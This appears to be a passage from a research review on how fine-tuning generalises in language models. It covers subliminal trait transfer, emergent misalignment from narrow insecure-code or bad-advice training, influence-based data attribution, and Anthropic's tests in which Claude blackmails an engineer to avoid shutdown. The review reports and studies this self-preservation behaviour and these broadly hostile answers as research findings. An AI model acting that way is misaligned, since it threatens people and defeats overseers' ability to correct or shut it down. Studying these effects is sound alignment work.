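Only the first row satisfies the theorem's condition, because even models that begin with identical random weights end up with different weights after pretraining on differently ordered data. Transfer is much stronger when models share a starting point, but weaker transfer can occur without one, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

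Part of the signal may simply be how often each number comes first in the teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues built new lists by drawing numbers independently with those frequencies, and these lists still produced 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that this is to be expected if the model's weights link traits to numbers arbitrarily, because a slightly different set of numbers could then correspond to an unrelated trait.

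### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment, unlike subliminal learning, can arise without a teacher, from fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with a security flaw and doesn't mention it. The model then gave some hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

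Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues made the effect easier to study. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights, and a single rank-1 LoRA correction was enough to cause it.

A model could instead have learned to give bad advice only about medicine. Soligo and colleagues later produced this narrow solution by penalising changes to the model's answers on other subjects. Compared with the narrow solution, the broad one reached a lower loss for a given size of weight change, and random disturbances of the weights damaged it less. It also had more effect on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that it uses a direction the model already relied on.

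The linear theory shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful advice depends on two adjustable weights, $u$ and $v$. The weight $u$ affects every subject with strength 3, while $v$ affects only medicine, with strength 1. Fine-tuning the model to give harmful medical advice sets its tendency in medicine to 1, so $3u+v=1$.

| Solution | $u$ | $v$ | Squared size of the change | Harmfulness on other subjects |
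|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Gradient descent on a linear model finds the smallest change that fits the data, so 90% of the harmfulness spreads to other subjects. The kernel gives the same figure as a ratio, since it is 9 between a medical prompt and a prompt on another subject, and 10 between two medical prompts. Training examples that require good answers on other subjects would force $u=0$, leaving only the narrow solution, which has ten times the squared size of the smallest change.

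The strengths of 3 and 1 are invented, and it is easy to choose them after seeing the result. To make a real prediction, we would have to measure them in the pretrained model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) come closest in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They found that they could use a model's activations on a question before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules to find a better-aligned solution with similar or lower training loss, but did not find a strong one.

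There is some doubt about how stable the phenomenon is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in response length. With the lengths equalised, the models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rates changed substantially when a different judge scored the same answers, and describes the reason the effects spread so broadly as still contested. The basic result has appeared in many model families, so it is unlikely to be an artefact, but a rate such as 20% depends heavily on the questions and the scoring.

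### Forecasting the effect of each example

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributes to a behaviour. If the estimates are good, a developer can use them before fine-tuning to remove the examples that would do damage. The simplest method applies the one-step formula at several points during training and adds up the results. Influence functions ask instead how the finished model would change if one example counted slightly more. For a behaviour $\phi$, such as the loss on a test question, and a training example with loss $\ell_i$, the answer is proportional to

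$$-\nabla\phi\cdot H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. A neural network's loss usually has flat directions, so $H$ has no inverse, and practitioners add a small constant to its diagonal to get an answer.

Singular learning theory, which allows for flat directions, suggests an alternative. Let each example's loss have its own weight $\beta_i$ in the posterior, so that the probability of the weights $w$ is proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-\sum_i\beta_i\ell_i(w)}$, where $\varphi$ is the prior. Differentiating the average of $\phi$ gives an exact identity:

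$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]}{\partial\beta_i} = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\ell_i)$$

One can disturb the trained weights many times, as in estimating the local learning coefficient, and each time record the loss on a training example and the loss on a test question. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving the training example more weight would lower the loss on the test question. When the loss is a quadratic bowl around the trained weights, this method reduces to the influence function. Philipp Kreer and colleagues developed it in 2025 for models with up to billions of weights, and reported state-of-the-art accuracy at predicting the results of retraining on different data.

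These methods estimate the effect of a small change near the current solution, so they could miss the kind of switch between solutions that singular learning theory itself describes. Subliminal learning is a separate difficulty because, if much of the signal is in how often each number appears, each list contributes very little, and a developer who looks for a few harmful examples will not find any.

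### How alignment training generalises in practice

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to misbehave in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. The table shows how often it misbehaved after training on different data.

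| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and the reasons for them | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row surprised the researchers because all of the roughly 10,000 examples showed an assistant behaving well in a situation much like the test. The last row is more surprising, because the AI in those examples isn't in a dilemma itself and takes no action, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. The advice model also did better on a broader automated audit. Training on test-like dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of such audits, so a developer who relied on that score would have overestimated the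 model's safety.

The quality of the responses mattered most. To make the advice data, Claude wrote responses and then revised them to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. With the same prompts but unrevised responses, misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller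 model, the benefits of training on constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Some of the improvements stayed narrow, even in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on those dilemmas. So good behaviour may not spread as readily as the bad behaviour that Betley and colleagues observed.

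The kernel formula could in principle allow for all of this, because the kernel depends on the response as well as the prompt, so two datasets with the same prompts can have different effects. To test this, one could measure the kernel between each of Anthropic's datasets and the test dilemmas before any fine-tuning, and check whether it ranks the advice data first. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

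### What theory predicted in advance

Explaining a result is much easier than predicting it, so the table sorts the main findings by whether they were predicted or were explained only after the experiment.

| Finding | Account |
|---|---|
| Kernel regression matches fine-tuned accuracy on most small classification tasks | Predicted, as a number |
| Training on rejected answers first improves DPO | Predicted, direction only |
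| Documents about the constitution reduce misbehaviour | Predicted, direction only, by informal reasoning |
| DPO lowers the probability of preferred answers | Explained afterwards |
| Traits pass through unrelated data when models share a starting point | Explained afterwards, for the first step |
| Narrow bad examples cause broad misalignment | Partly explained afterwards |
| Weak transfer between unrelated models | Unexplained |
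| Transfer peaks at a middling LoRA rank | Unexplained |
| A little advice data works as well as far more test-like data | Unexplained, apart from an informal hypothesis |

The only numerical prediction is for classification with a few dozen examples per class, where the model could often do much of the task already. Kutasov and colleagues expected the constitution documents to bring an improvement by changing what the model had learned in pretraining, but they had no way to calculate its size. They also say they don't fully understand why documents work better than the same content in chat form.

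Emergent misalignment is the clearest failure of prediction. Soligo and colleagues report that experts in a preregistered survey did not foresee it. The linear theory already allowed for it in 2025, since a large kernel between insecure code and other questions would have been a warning. But no one had a reason to measure that kernel.
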